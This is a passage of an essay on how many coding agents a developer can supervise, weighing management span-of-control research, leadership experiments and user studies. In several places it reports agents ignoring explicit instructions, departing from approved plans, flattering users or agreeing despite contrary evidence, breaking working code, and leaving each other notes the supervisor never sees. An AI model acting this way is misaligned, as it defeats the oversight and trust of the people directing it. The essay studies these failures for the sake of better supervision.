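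Requiring every reviewer to agree also means more false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models often report errors in correct code, and that more elaborate instructions can make this worse. If each of five reviewing agents independently objects to 10% of correct changes, 41% of correct changes will draw at least one objection. If other agents settle these disputes, they may break working code, as GPT-5.5 did. Sending the disputes to the person instead takes up her time, so she can supervise fewer agents.

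*The End of Code Review* also suggests training reviewing agents to say "I don't know" when they aren't sure. This would turn some silent errors into questions, which is what management by exception needs, but answering the questions would take the supervisor's time. Suppose the writing agents still escalate 10% of their tasks, and the reviewing agents pass her another 20% because they can't decide. If each one takes her 0.2 of the task time, her span would be about 17 agents, well short of 50 but twice what she could manage if she checked everything herself.

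## Do the limits on a human manager's span apply to agents?

Rémy Duthu of Mergify limited himself to two agents and defended the limit by comparing it to a manager's span of control. A limit on human managers is a useful guide only if the reasons for it also apply to agents, even though people have managed each other for far longer than they have directed coding agents. The reasons for the most famous limit, five or six subordinates, were weak even for people.

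### A hundred relationships

The usual argument for that limit is arithmetical and first appeared in 1933. Graicunas (1937), in *Relationship in Organization*, argued that supervisors underestimate their burden because they count only their subordinates, when they also have to deal with the relationships among them.

His example is a supervisor, Tom, with two subordinates, Dick and Harry. Tom can speak to each of them alone, which makes two direct relationships. Dick and Harry also have opinions of each other, which makes two cross relationships, and Tom must keep both in mind when the two have to work together in his absence. Tom can also speak to Dick with Harry present, or to Harry with Dick present, and each man behaves differently in front of the other. That adds two group relationships, for a total of six.

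For *n* subordinates, the three kinds grow at different rates:

- Direct relationships: *n*.
- Cross relationships: *n*(*n* − 1), because each subordinate has a relationship with each of the others.
- Group relationships: *n*(2^(*n*−1) − 1), because each subordinate can meet the supervisor in the company of any combination of the others.

Together they come to *n*(2^(*n*−1) + *n* − 1).

| Subordinates | Direct | Cross | Group | Total |
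|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 44 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 75 | 100 |
| 6 | 6 | 30 | 186 | 222 |
| 12 | 12 | 132 | 24,564 | 24,708 |

A supervisor who adds a fifth subordinate gets 25% more labor but 127% more relationships to manage. Graicunas concluded that nobody should have more than five subordinates, and "most probably, only four", unless the work is routine.

His conclusion doesn't follow from the arithmetic. He gets from the table to a limit by assuming that a supervisor can watch at most 12 cross and 28 group relationships. Those are the figures for four subordinates, so he has assumed the answer. He also admits that he can't say how much each kind of relationship should weigh, and when he counts more sparingly, he gets 41 relationships for five subordinates instead of 100. His other argument is that most people can repeat no more than six digits after hearing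 them once, but a manager doesn't have to hold her staff in short-term memory.

Lyndall Urwick, a British management consultant, turned the arithmetic into a rule. According to *Span of Control* (Nickols, 2012), he had helped Graicunas formulate the paper. In a 1956 Harvard Business Review article, Urwick wrote that no superior can directly supervise more than "five or, at the most, six subordinates whose work interlocks". He reasoned that each new subordinate adds a little capacity and a lot of coordination, so the extra coordination soon outweighs what the person contributes.

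Urwick's rule limits a manager's span only when subordinates depend on each other's work, because cross and group relationships matter only then. Graicunas had made the same exception for subordinates who work independently. A British general commanding an infantry division in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three of them led brigades that had no regular dealings with one another.

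Suppose a developer directs five agents on five unrelated projects. She has only five relationships to manage, because no agent depends on another's work. If all five work on the same code, she also has to manage the cross relationships, since one agent's change can break another's. But the group relationships mostly disappear, because an agent doesn't hold back when another is listening. The total is then *n* + *n*(*n* − 1), or *n*². By that count, ten agents come to 100 relationships, the same number Graicunas found for five employees, while ten employees would come to 5,210.

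This doesn't mean the right number of agents is ten, since nobody has shown that 100 relationships is the most a person can handle. But if Graicunas was right about why large teams are hard to supervise, the difficulty should grow much more slowly as you add agents than as you add people.

### The cost of another layer

In *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946), Herbert Simon argued that the principle of limiting a manager's span of control was little better than a proverb. He observed that proverbs tend to come in contradictory pairs, and this one conflicts with the advice to keep the number of levels in an organization to a minimum. If each manager has fewer subordinates, the organization needs more levels.

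He illustrated this with two proposals for a small health department. The first would appoint a chief inspector and a head nurse, because all eleven employees report to the health officer, who is overloaded. The second, for a department that already has those two posts, would abolish them because they delay decisions and keep well-trained staff busy with administration. Both proposals sound sensible, and neither principle helps in choosing between them.

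Simon had another reason to worry about levels. If two people in different branches of a large organization need a decision, the matter has to go up to a superior they share, and instructions then have to come back down. Narrow spans add levels to that route. He also complained that advocates of small spans had suggested three, five and even eleven without explaining how they chose the number. This is slightly unfair to Graicunas, who gave an explanation in a volume that Simon cites, although it adds little because it assumes its answer.

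*Span of Control and Public Organizations* (Meier and Bohte, 2003) gives an example of how a narrower span adds supervisors and layers. An organization with 600 production workers needs 202 supervisors in five layers if the span is four, but 150 supervisors in four layers if the span is five.

A developer who puts orchestrators between herself and her subagents also adds a layer, but she doesn't have to pay salaries for it. This weakens one of the main arguments for wide spans. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* uses a mathematical model to weigh wages against the time decisions take. In the model, spans should get wider toward the bottom of a hierarchy, but the differences shrink as wages matter less and disappear if wages don't matter at all. The paper uses this to explain why armies have more uniform spans than businesses. Orchestrators cost money to run, but far less than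 managers, so a developer has less reason than a company to give the lowest layer a very wide span.

The delay is smaller too, since agents can pass messages up and down in seconds. But Simon's shared superior is still a person. If two orchestrators need a decision only the developer can make, such as which customers a new price applies to, both branches may have to wait for her.

### Twelve, fifty and ninety subordinates

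Managers routinely exceed Urwick's limit. The average American manager had 12 direct reports in April 2026, according to *The megamanager era* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a Fortune article that credits the figure to both the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the polling firm Gallup. Meta's applied AI engineering division had planned for 50 employees per manager. These figures don't show that anyone can supervise that many people well. Lichtenberg also cites a Gartner survey in which 75% of human resources leaders thought managers were already overwhelmed.

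No single span could suit both a chief executive and a supervisor on the factory floor. In the mid-20th century, Joan Woodward studied more than 200 British industrial firms. As Meier and Bohte recount, she found that chief executives had a median of six direct subordinates and at most 12, while first-line supervisors in mass production averaged 50 and sometimes had 90.

In *Defining the Span of Control*, Ouchi and Dowling (1974) complained that scholars used the term in so many ways that it was no longer useful for communication. Different definitions produced very different average spans and changed how strongly span correlated with other features of an organization. They proposed keeping the term as a measure of how closely a superior and her subordinates are in contact.

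A good test of a claim about agents is whether it distinguishes the number of agents a developer supervises from how closely she supervises them. Two developers with six sessions each have the same number of direct reports, but if only one of them reads every change, she is in much closer contact with the work.

Luther Gulick, who edited the 1937 volume with Urwick, thought a manager could supervise more people if they did similar work, the organization was stable, and everyone was in the same building. Meier and Bohte tested his ideas on 678 Texas school districts from 1994 to 1997. Administrators in schools had an average of 13.8 teachers each, but the figure ranged from 3 to 30.5. Spans were narrower where staff roles were more varied and where more teachers left each year, and wider where teachers had more experience.

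The mix of roles should matter with agents too. If ten agents each update one outdated library, the developer checks ten versions of the same problem, and after the third she knows what to look for. If one agent is changing the database, another the payment page and a third the login system, she has to recall different risks for each one.

Staff stability works differently with agents. An agent never resigns, but when its maker replaces the underlying model, the developer in effect gets a whole new staff overnight. The developer knew which mistakes the old model tended to make and must now learn the new one's habits. In Texas, turnover had a small effect, as ten percentage points more turnover was associated with about 0.3 fewer teachers per administrator, but no district replaced everybody at once.

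Meier and Bohte also found that districts with wider spans had better test scores, after allowing for class size, teachers' pay and experience, and students' income and ethnicity. Ten more teachers per administrator went with scores about 1.1 points higher, a modest difference. The cause could run the other way, since schools that work well may need fewer administrators. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that any span above six is too wide.

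Two studies make a universal number look even less likely. *Structure and the Performance of Public Organizations* (Bohte and Meier, 2001) used the same districts and found that span mattered most when the task was moderately difficult. Closer supervision presumably adds little when the work is easy and isn't enough when it is extremely hard. *The Many Faces of Span of Control* (Theobald and Nicholson-Crotty) examined nearly 600 public bureaucracies and found some evidence that a structure that helps with one goal can hinder another. Similarly, the number of agents that helps a software team release features quickly may be too high to keep faults low.

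### Why small spans helped airlines

Wide spans went with better results in Texas schools, but the opposite was true at airports. In *Supervisory Span, Relational Coordination and Flight Departure Performance*, Gittell (2001) studied how four American airlines prepared planes for departure at nine sites. She surveyed employees and compared their answers and their supervisors' spans with company performance records. Sites with smaller spans performed better, and their staff coordinated better.

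A flight departure involves many groups that depend on one another. Gittell's slides, on the Minneapolis Fed's website, show twelve, including pilots, mechanics, caterers, fuelers, cabin cleaners and baggage agents. If the cleaners are late, boarding is late, and a late bag can hold up a plane that is otherwise ready. Teachers mostly work in separate classrooms, and a bad mathematics lesson doesn't stop the history lesson next door.

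The two studies may disagree because the work was different, which would fit Urwick's rule about interlocking work. They also measured performance differently, which could also explain the disagreement. Nine sites is a small sample, and airlines that chose small spans may have been better run in other ways.

Gittell's interviews and observations suggest that supervisors with small spans achieved this by working alongside their staff and giving them intensive coaching and feedback. A developer can't build goodwill between two agents by coaching them. If her agents' work is as interdependent as the work of a flight departure, she will need to coordinate it another way, such as by deciding in advance which agent may change which files.

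### Four operations at once

Anesthesiology is a closer match to supervising agents. In American hospitals, one anesthesiologist often covers several overlapping operations, with a nurse anesthetist or trainee in each room doing most of the moment-to-moment work. The anesthesiologist is there for the critical parts and for emergencies. The cases are also independent, so Graicunas would count no cross relationships between them.

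*Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (Burns and colleagues, 2022) compared deaths within 30 days and major complications among 578,815 matched patients who had major surgery at 23 American hospitals between 2010 and 2017.

| Operations the anesthesiologist covered, on average | Patients who died or had a major complication |
|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 5.06% |
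| More than 2, up to 3 | 5.25% |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 5.75% |

The difference between the first and last rows is about one extra patient in every 145. The study is observational, so busy anesthesiologists may have worked under other difficulties that the matching did not account for. But it suggests that spreading attention over more cases leads to worse results even when the cases are completely independent, where Urwick's rule would set no limit. A likely reason for the worse results is that two patients sometimes need the anesthesiologist at the same moment, much as two agents can be stuck at once.

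The results also show why a safe number in one field isn't a safe number in another. A hospital may well decide that one more harmed patient in 145 is too many. Suppose a developer went from two agents to four and faults in her code rose by the same proportion, from 5.06 to 5.75 per hundred changes. She would probably accept that in return for twice as many changes to an internal reporting tool, where she can repair a fault in ten minutes, but she shouldn't accept it for software that controls an infusion pump. Her agents and attention are the same in both cases, but a mistake in the pump software could do far more harm.

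### What agents don't need from a supervisor

Much of what limits human managers doesn't apply to managing agents. Lichtenberg writes that when a manager goes from six direct reports to 12, coaching and mentoring suffer first, because the manager can't give each person as many hours. An agent has no career to discuss, and a developer can do much of the coaching through standing instructions.

Conflict largely disappears too. Two reviewing agents may disagree about whether a change is safe, and somebody must then decide, but neither will hold a grudge. Urwick feared that a manager with too many subordinates would seem indecisive and damage their morale, and Nickols quotes him as saying that nothing "rots morale more quickly". Waiting for a decision doesn't make an agent less willing to work.

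The management theorist Elliott Jaques thought a manager could have as many immediate subordinates as she could know well enough to judge personally. A developer also has to judge her agents, but when several sessions use the same model, what she learns about one is good evidence about the others. The work of judging them therefore doesn't grow in proportion to the number of sessions. The drawback is that copies of one model also tend to overlook the same things.

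The LessWrong commenter who has worked on software for directing agents guessed that the technical parts make up only 30% of managing people. If that also held for hours, and the technical part took no more time with an agent than with an employee, a manager with 12 reports who dropped the other 70% of the work could supervise 40 agents. There are good reasons to think the technical part takes more time with an agent, which would make the number lower.

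### Agents that change the same code

Interdependence is the part of the old theory that applies most directly. Suppose an online shop's code has a function called `get_price`. One agent renames it `get_net_price` and updates every place that uses it. Another agent, working from a copy of the code made before the rename, adds a new page that calls `get_price`. Each agent's tests pass. The two changes touch different lines, so the merge software detects no conflict, and the new page fails when a customer opens it.

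Neither agent could have detected the fault, because it lies in a cross relationship. Only someone who knows about both changes, or a test that runs on the combined code, can find it. Giving each agent its own copy of the project stops agents from deleting each other's unfinished work, as Jarred Sumner's agents did early in the Bun port. But it also postpones this kind of conflict until the merge.

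Five changes to the same code make 10 pairs that could conflict, and ten changes make 45. If the developer divides the ten into two groups of five that work on separate parts of the program, only 20 pairs remain, slightly fewer than the 21 left by cutting the number of agents from ten to seven. Kathy Kam's engineers at Kiro divide the work in advance for this reason.

A supervisor can only account for relationships she knows about. If two agents leave each other notes in a file she never opens, one can adopt the other's mistake without her seeing the connection.

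### Work that a supervisor can measure

A factory supervisor can supervise 90 people partly because she doesn't have to watch them. *V.A. Graicunas and the Span of Control* (1974) notes that the usual limit doesn't apply at the lowest level of a business, where workers repeat one operation and the supervisor controls the work through each person's output figures. For example, she knows most of what she needs to know about a worker if 198 of the 200 brackets he made fit the gauge.

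Developers can easily get output figures for code, but most of these, such as the number of changes an agent merged today, don't measure whether the code is correct. The closest equivalent to the bracket gauge is a set of tests that somebody wrote independently of the agent. Because Bun had such tests, Sumner was closer to the factory supervisor than to a chief executive. A developer whose agents are designing a new feature starts without them.

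Measurement matters more with agents than with employees, because the supervisor has fewer other safeguards against faulty work. An engineer who isn't sure about her work often says so, or asks a colleague, who mentions it to the manager. She may also dislike having her name on something broken. After a year, the manager knows whose work needs extra checking. With an agent, the developer has the finished change, the log and the agent's own report. If none of these reveals a fault, the developer can't count on learning about it another way.

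The finding that span matters most for moderately difficult tasks may apply here, though nobody has tested it with agents. A developer can run as many agents as she likes on tasks they always get right, and running fewer won't help much on tasks they always fail. Her attention makes the biggest difference on tasks in between, where agents usually succeed but sometimes produce something that only looks right, and much everyday software work probably falls there.

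### The pace of the work

Graicunas's formula has no variable for time, so a subordinate who finishes one piece of work a month counts as the same burden as one who finishes ten a day. This mattered little when all subordinates were people, because people in similar jobs work at roughly similar speeds.

Agents finish tasks far sooner than human engineers do. A manager with 12 engineers who each complete two pieces of work a week has 24 results to check. A developer with four agents that each complete a task every 40 minutes would have 48 in an eight-hour day and 240 in a five-day week, ten times as many as the manager. The agents' tasks may well be smaller, and the developer could let some agents sit idle. But even if each task took only a fifth as long to check, the developer would spend twice as long checking as the manager if all four agents kept working.

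Managers have also had help with review that this developer may lack. Engineers on a human team usually review each other's code, so the manager doesn't have to read anything for most of the 24 results. A developer who works alone with four agents does both the managing and the reviewing.

Fan-out handles this better than span of control because it accounts for the length of each run. Speed also means that a mistake noticed late does more damage. An employee who misunderstands her instructions in the morning may have wasted half a day by lunch, but her manager can easily correct her. In the same time, an agent that misunderstands can finish the wrong change and start four more that build on it.

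### Why the number doesn't carry over

The findings from management research that carry over from people to agents are about what makes a span larger or smaller. A person should be able to supervise more agents when their tasks are alike, they work on separate code, and a reliable test can tell good results from bad. She should supervise fewer when the tasks depend on each other, the model is new to her, or a mistake would do serious damage.

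The numbers for human managers don't carry over to agents. Urwick based his limit of five or six on relationships that mostly arise between people, and the American average of 12 reflects jobs that include coaching, appraisal and settling quarrels. Removing those duties should raise the number, while the speed of the work and the lack of informal warnings should lower it. Nobody has measured either effect, so we don't know whether a person should generally supervise more agents than people, or fewer.

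The number of agents a developer can supervise may change within a week. On Monday she has 20 agents updating libraries in 20 projects, each with thorough tests, and she looks only at the three that fail. On Tuesday she has three agents reorganizing the code that charges customers' cards. The agents keep making changes that invalidate each other's assumptions, and the tests cover only about half of what could go wrong. By mid-morning she has stopped one agent to keep up with the other two.

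## Which managerial skills improve results with agents

The skills of a good manager could carry over from people to agents, even if the right number of subordinates does not. Kilo hires former managers on that assumption. Testing it requires measuring how well the same person leads people and directs agents, then checking whether the two are correlated. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) did this with 249 leaders in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents*, although the teams solved puzzles instead of writing software.

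### A strange fish and its virus

In one puzzle, a leader and three followers must identify a fish's species and the virus it has. Each question has five possible answers. Every member gets eight clues, four of which nobody else has. Some clues rule out an answer, such as a report that the fish lacks the yellowfish's spotted scales. Others are useless, such as one about where greenfish feed.

Nobody on the team can solve the puzzle alone. The followers can write only to the leader, so she has to ask them for their clues, decide which ones matter and keep track of time. She then divides 100% among the five possible answers. If the clues leave two answers equally likely, the perfect response gives each 50%.

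Each leader did this with six teams of people and six teams of AI agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. About half the leaders began with people and the rest with agents, so that practice wouldn't favor either kind of team.

A team may score well because its leader is good or because its followers happen to be bright. To separate the two, Weidmann and colleagues randomly assigned each leader to six groups. Differences between followers partly even out across the groups, so a leader's average score estimates her own effect. Some of that effect comes from typing fast or being good at logic, so the researchers tested every leader alone beforehand on typing, reasoning and a solo version of the puzzle. They could then remove the part of the effect that these "hard skills" predicted.

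The leader made a large difference. Leaders one standard deviation above average, which is better than about five in six, solved 53% of the problems correctly, while those one standard deviation below solved 10%.

Leaders who did well with people mostly did well with agents too. The correlation between the two scores was 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match, and 0.69 after controlling for hard skills. Both figures include a correction for the noise in scores based on only six teams. Without the correction, they are 0.67 and 0.52.

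Good leaders of both people and agents asked more questions and had more back-and-forth exchanges, but didn't write more words. Expressing positive emotion was associated with better results from people, but not from agents. The researchers didn't instruct anyone to ask more questions, though, so good leaders may just be quicker to notice what they don't know.

### What the puzzles leave out

Weidmann and colleagues used AI followers in place of people to measure leadership more cheaply. NBER's *Leadership Skills* (2025), a summary of the experiment, puts the cost at $23 per participant with AI followers and $114 with human ones. The researchers wanted to predict someone's results with people from their results with agents, but an employer hiring people to direct agents needs the opposite prediction. The correlation is the same in both directions, but it was measured with chat agents that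 had much the same instructions as the human followers.

Directing coding agents also differs from leading a team in the puzzle because the developer often knows things the agent needs, as with the old refund module in the sales-tax example, whereas in the puzzle the followers know things the leader needs. The followers also never handed in finished work, so the leaders had no silent errors to catch. Every team had three followers, so the experiment can't show how many agents a good leader could handle. Because both tests used the same kind of puzzle, part of the correlation may come from skill at such puzzles that the solo tests didn't measure.

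A second experiment suggests why the same people might do well with both. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025), 667 people solved reasoning problems with and without AI. GPT-4o raised their performance by 29 percentage points, and a much smaller model by 23. Skill at working with the AI was distinct from skill at solving problems alone. People who were better at inferring what others know and think, an ability psychologists call theory of mind, did better with AI but not on their own.

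That ability would also help a manager, who has to guess what an employee doesn't know before explaining it. But Riedl and Weidmann didn't measure management, and some of their estimates are imprecise. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), people who scored zero on theory of mind got no benefit from AI. The interval around that estimate runs from −0.84 to 0.70, so the data are also compatible with a considerable benefit or loss.

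### Twenty professionals and a missing column

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) studied a task much closer to ordinary agent work. They gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, a task a company had used in hiring data scientists. The participants included designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists, and all used the same coding agent.

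Participants were told in the instructions that the data had no column showing who had left. They had to construct a substitute, and the agent tended to do this badly. Suppose it marks everyone who works more than 50 hours a week as likely to leave, then uses working hours to predict who is likely to leave. The model will look extremely accurate, but only because it reproduces the agent's own rule, an error data scientists call label leakage.

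Fifteen participants produced a trained model, and 11 of those models had label leakage. None of those 11 participants noticed the leakage, although four were experts in data science.

Experts scored 51% on questions about what they had built, against 22% for novices, but they finished less of the task. Their work was somewhat more valid (59% against 50%), though with so few participants that gap could easily be chance. Participants who stayed more involved understood the result better but completed less of the task. One designer sent two prompts and delivered everything the task asked for, but couldn't answer any of the questions about it.

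Expertise didn't help people who didn't use it. Three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding. One of them delegated the work to three subagents, chose not to monitor them, and ran out of time before he could review their output. Ma and colleagues present their findings as a source of hypotheses, which is about as much as a study of 20 people from one company can support.

### Useful with agents, or learned from managing people

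A skill that helps with agents may not come from managing people. In the sales-tax example, knowing the code can be enough to write a good brief. The table shows separately whether each skill helps with agents and whether it carries over from managing people.

| Skill | Does it help with agents? | Does it carry over from managing people? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | Yes in puzzles, less clear with coding agents | Tested, but only in puzzles |
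| Motivating | No benefit found | Contradicted, but only in puzzles |
| Specifying and splitting work | Yes, mostly from observation | Only reported |
| Judging results | Yes, but experts often fail at it too | Only reported |
| Calibrating trust | Probably | Only reported |
| Coaching | Sometimes, in written form | Only reported |

### Questions and encouragement

Asking questions is the skill with the best evidence, because the same leaders did it with both people and agents, and it was associated with success in both cases. With coding agents, it seems to help mainly by improving the person's understanding. In the study by Ma and colleagues, six participants planned their work mostly by asking the agent questions. Their notebooks were about as valid as those of people who pasted the task into the prompt (50% against 51%), but less than half as complete.

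The wording of a question may matter more with agents than with people. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) sorted complaints from 163,487 Reddit posts into 23 types of failure, then asked 73 experienced users about them. Of the 17 who rated agents' tendency to agree with the user despite contrary evidence, 15 had experienced it. Asking an agent "Which inputs would make this fail?" is therefore better than asking "Is this safe to merge?", which suggests the answer.

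The evidence on motivation is limited to one finding, that positive emotion helped with people but not with agents. A short puzzle doesn't test longer efforts to motivate someone, such as helping an employee recover her drive after a bad year, but agents don't need those efforts.

Practice at working closely with people may not help much either. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* asked developers how well they had worked with an agent and with a human partner in pair programming, where two people share one task. Among the 140 who could compare the two, about as many had done better with a person as with an agent. Those who had done better with a person had more pair programming experience on average. These are self-ratings, and according to the study, it isn't obvious how to interpret them.

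### Briefs and smaller pieces

A good brief tells the agent what it can't find out by itself. *Agentic Much?* (2026) describes a study that observed 19 developers using the coding tool Cursor. The main barrier was the agent's lack of project-specific knowledge, and developers who supplied it had more success. Briefing well in this study therefore required knowing the software, which a manager from another company wouldn't.

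An agent may not follow even a clear brief. In the Reddit posts, 13.0% of the failures were agents ignoring an explicit instruction, and another 11.5% were agents departing from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved. Together with two rarer types of planning failure, these problems fell from 31% of reported failures in January 2025 to 21% in June 2026. These are shares of the failures reported by people who complain on Reddit, an unusual sample, so they don't show how often agents disobey.

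Developers also have to specify in the brief what the agent may do without asking. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students sometimes regretted delegating a task even though the agent had made no error. They wanted to decide in advance which actions it could take alone and to approve the rest. The paper calls this managing the agent, although none of the students used the word.

One reason to split an agent's work into short stretches is that small error rates compound. Alenezi (2026) calculates in *From Determinism to Delegation* that an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 dependent steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. If the developer checks after every five steps, each stretch goes right 77% of the time, and she loses at most five steps of work to a mistake. This assumes that mistakes are independent and that she catches them when she checks.

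*AutoAnalysis* (2026), which pools many experiments on people working with AI, found larger gains when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. AI helped most when it was better at the task than the person, and brought no clear gain when the person was better. To split work well, a developer therefore has to know which parts the agent does better than she does.

Before the team puzzles, Weidmann and colleagues had leaders play a game that involved assigning workers to tasks according to each worker's relative strengths. Scores in this game were among the strongest predictors of success with people and with agents. But the puzzles didn't require leaders to divide any work, so this is only indirect evidence that skill at assigning work carries over.

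In the study by Ma and colleagues, the five people who explored the data and broke the task down produced more valid work than those who pasted the task in whole (65% against 51%), but they completed far less (18% against 82%). Splitting the task may have made their work more valid, but four of the five were experts, and their expertise may explain both the better work and their ability to see where to divide the task.

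### Judging the result

Even in the leadership experiment, the best predictor of a leader's total contribution was how well she solved such puzzles alone. Weidmann and colleagues expected this, since they had designed the solo test to measure the same reasoning that the team puzzle requires. The result still counts against the idea that management skill can replace knowledge of the work.

The 11 unnoticed cases of label leakage show how hard it is to judge an agent's work. Ma and colleagues also gave their participants a flawed analysis to review without AI. Most (70%) noticed that it had wrongly excluded people who didn't use the product, but nobody noticed that the text described a negative relationship when there was practically none in the numbers. Reading closely isn't enough to find the second mistake, because a reviewer has to compare the claim with the evidence for it. Two participants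 who read the agent's output carefully scored only 38% on validity, and one of them said she couldn't pick out the problems but would keep reading.

People who can't judge an agent's work may not realize this until they have to change it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared 59 computer science students, some using a coding agent and others a chatbot. At first the agent made students more productive and hid differences in their background skill. But the students who used it understood their code less well, which made it harder to extend in a second task.

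Experienced developers appear to review differently. According to *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, a project's core developers suggest alternative solutions and improve the code's maintainability, while peripheral developers mostly fix bugs. Core developers also have higher merge rates, but this may not be due to better judgment. They mainly delegate documentation and tests, which are probably easier to get accepted than changes to the program itself.

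Managers regularly judge other people's work, and Mollick credits his executive MBA students' success partly to that practice. Nobody has tested whether it helps with agents when the manager doesn't know the subject. The results with experts suggest that it wouldn't be enough.

### Knowing how far to trust an agent

Calibrating trust means relying on an agent as much as its performance justifies, and no more. Perneti thinks tech leads are already practiced at this.

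In the study by Ma and colleagues, people who trusted agents more before the session were more confident in their results afterward (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied, but their work was neither more complete nor more valid. Novices also overestimated their own involvement. They rated it about one point higher than the researchers did, on a five-point scale from leaving everything to the agent to doing everything oneself. Experts' ratings of themselves roughly matched the researchers' ratings on average.

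Comfort with delegating may matter more than trust in agents. *CollabSkill* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) paired workers with agents on tasks from their own occupations. According to Ma and colleagues' summary of the results, comfort with delegation contributed more to skill at working with agents than trust did. Managers have usually had to get comfortable handing over work, so they may have an advantage here. But the finding is only an association, and in Ma and colleagues' own study, people's stated willingness to delegate did not predict well how much they actually delegated.

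People also learn too slowly from an agent's record. Participants in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) changed their estimate of an AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as the evidence justified. These estimates strongly affected what they delegated, while knowing more about AI had no reliable effect.

People also tend to remember agents' failures poorly. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 users about a time an agent had let them down, only 36 described a specific failure of delegation. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology unprompted, but 13 of the 16 people who later read about it had experienced it. Users expected the most serious types of failure to be the hardest to notice. A developer who relies on her general impression of an agent will therefore probably overestimate its reliability.

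Feedback may help developers get better results with agents. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyzed earlier experiments in which AI gave people advice. Explanations from the AI were associated with better joint results when people also learned whether the answers were right, and with worse results when they didn't. A developer could get such feedback by recording which agent changes later needed repair. Without a record, she may never connect a fault with the change she approved months earlier.

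The leadership experiment is weak evidence that this skill is similar with people and with agents. Leaders who judged their own performance accurately did slightly better with both, although the result for agents could be due to chance. Overconfident people were more eager to lead both kinds of team, which is a reason not to choose supervisors by asking for volunteers.

### Coaching by file

Coaching an agent mostly means writing a "skill", a file of instructions that the agent reads when it does a certain kind of work. A participant in *From Watching to Steering* (2026) called such a file "really necessary" because he had to repeat the same instructions before he had one.

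*Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found that agents did no better with a file tailored to the individual developer than with a generic file drawn from many developers' sessions, or with a file belonging to another developer chosen at random. This suggests that coaching an agent is not a personal skill, because if it were, a file based on a good coach's own sessions should work better than a generic one. Agents with the generic file scored 68.4 for completing tasks, about three points more than agents with no file. The results also varied with which model wrote the file and which one used it.

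This counts against the idea that good coaches have an advantage with agents, at least for files that a model writes from a developer's sessions. A developer who writes the file herself might put more of her judgment into it. If she writes a good one, her colleagues can copy it in seconds, which nobody can do with a manager's talent for coaching.

### Separating management skill from technical skill

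The research lacks a comparison of people who have the same technical skill but differ in how well they manage. Comparing senior and junior engineers can't separate the effects of the two skills, because seniority usually brings both. Alenezi also notes that the common claim that senior engineers adapt more readily to agents is still a hypothesis, with mixed results from controlled studies.

An experiment could separate management skill from technical skill by measuring both before participants use agents. Researchers would test management skill as Weidmann and colleagues did, by randomly assigning each participant to several human teams and averaging the results. They couldn't use the cheaper version with AI followers, because it would partly measure skill with AI, which is what they want to explain. They would test technical skill with a solo programming and code-review exercise.

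The researchers would then recruit people with all four combinations of strong and weak managerial and programming skills, including good managers who are mediocre programmers and excellent programmers who manage badly. In an ordinary sample of engineers, the two skills may occur together too often to separate their effects.

Participants would all direct the same coding agents on the same unfamiliar project, so nobody would already know the code. Each person would do several tasks, each with a random number of agents from one to six. Hidden tests would check the results, and some of the agents' work would contain planted silent errors. A week later, participants would have to extend what they had built, because *(Im)Paired Programming* suggests that poor understanding shows up only then.

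The analysis would fit an equation such as:

result = *a* + *b* × management skill + *c* × technical skill + *d* × (management skill × technical skill)

If *b* is clearly above zero, a better manager gets more out of agents than an equally good programmer who manages less well. If *b* is near zero and *c* is large, companies should hire for technical skill. If only *d* is positive, management skill mainly helps people who also know the work. A study with about 200 participants would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 between management skill and results. Measuring their leadership at $114 each would cost roughly $23,000, and the programming sessions would cost much more.

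This would still not show that management training helps, because people who lead well may differ in other ways that the tests don't measure. To find out, the researchers could randomly assign half the participants to a course in delegating and giving feedback, while the rest spend the same number of hours on code review. Both groups would then direct agents again.

To show which skill matters, researchers could have a strong manager and a strong programmer each write a brief for an agent to carry out. They would then plant errors in the results and have the manager and the programmer separately review both. If the manager's briefs led to better first drafts but the programmer caught more of the errors, a company would do better to have the manager write the briefs and the programmer review the work than to look for one person who is good at both.

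## What counts as supervising an agent, and who answers for its work

Addy Osmani stops at three or four agents, while Kathy Kam says an engineer on her team might have 50. Part of the gap comes from what people mean by supervising. Supervising an agent can mean understanding its work, checking its results, or only being able to notice a failure and stop it. These standards take very different amounts of time.

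### One payment change, three standards

Suppose an online shop sometimes gets no reply from its card payment processor, and a developer asks an agent to make the shop try again after ten seconds. The agent's change works if the original request never arrived. But if the payment went through and only the reply was lost, the customer pays twice. Programmers usually prevent this by sending the same identifying number with every attempt at a payment, so that the processor can recognize a repeat. The agent's code generates a new number for each attempt, so the processor treats the second attempt as a new payment.

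To understand the work, the developer reads the change until she can explain to a colleague what happens in each case, including when the reply is missing. If she knows what the number is for, she will probably see that it changes.

She checks the results by running the tests and trying a purchase with the payment processor switched off. Everything passes because nobody wrote a test in which the payment succeeds but the processor's reply is lost. She could have found the fault with that test, without reading any code.

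She can notice and stop a failure without looking at this change. She has already set things up so that new code goes to 1% of customers at first, an alarm sounds if the shop takes more payments than it has orders, and one command restores the old version. A few customers pay twice before the alarm sounds. She then restores the old version and refunds them.

The table applies the fan-out formula to a 40-minute run with a 5-minute brief. The review times are invented.

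| Standard | Review time per change | Agents she can keep busy | What happens to the double charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the work | 35 min | 2 | She probably finds it before release |
| Check the results | 5 min | 5 | She finds it only if a test covers the missing reply |
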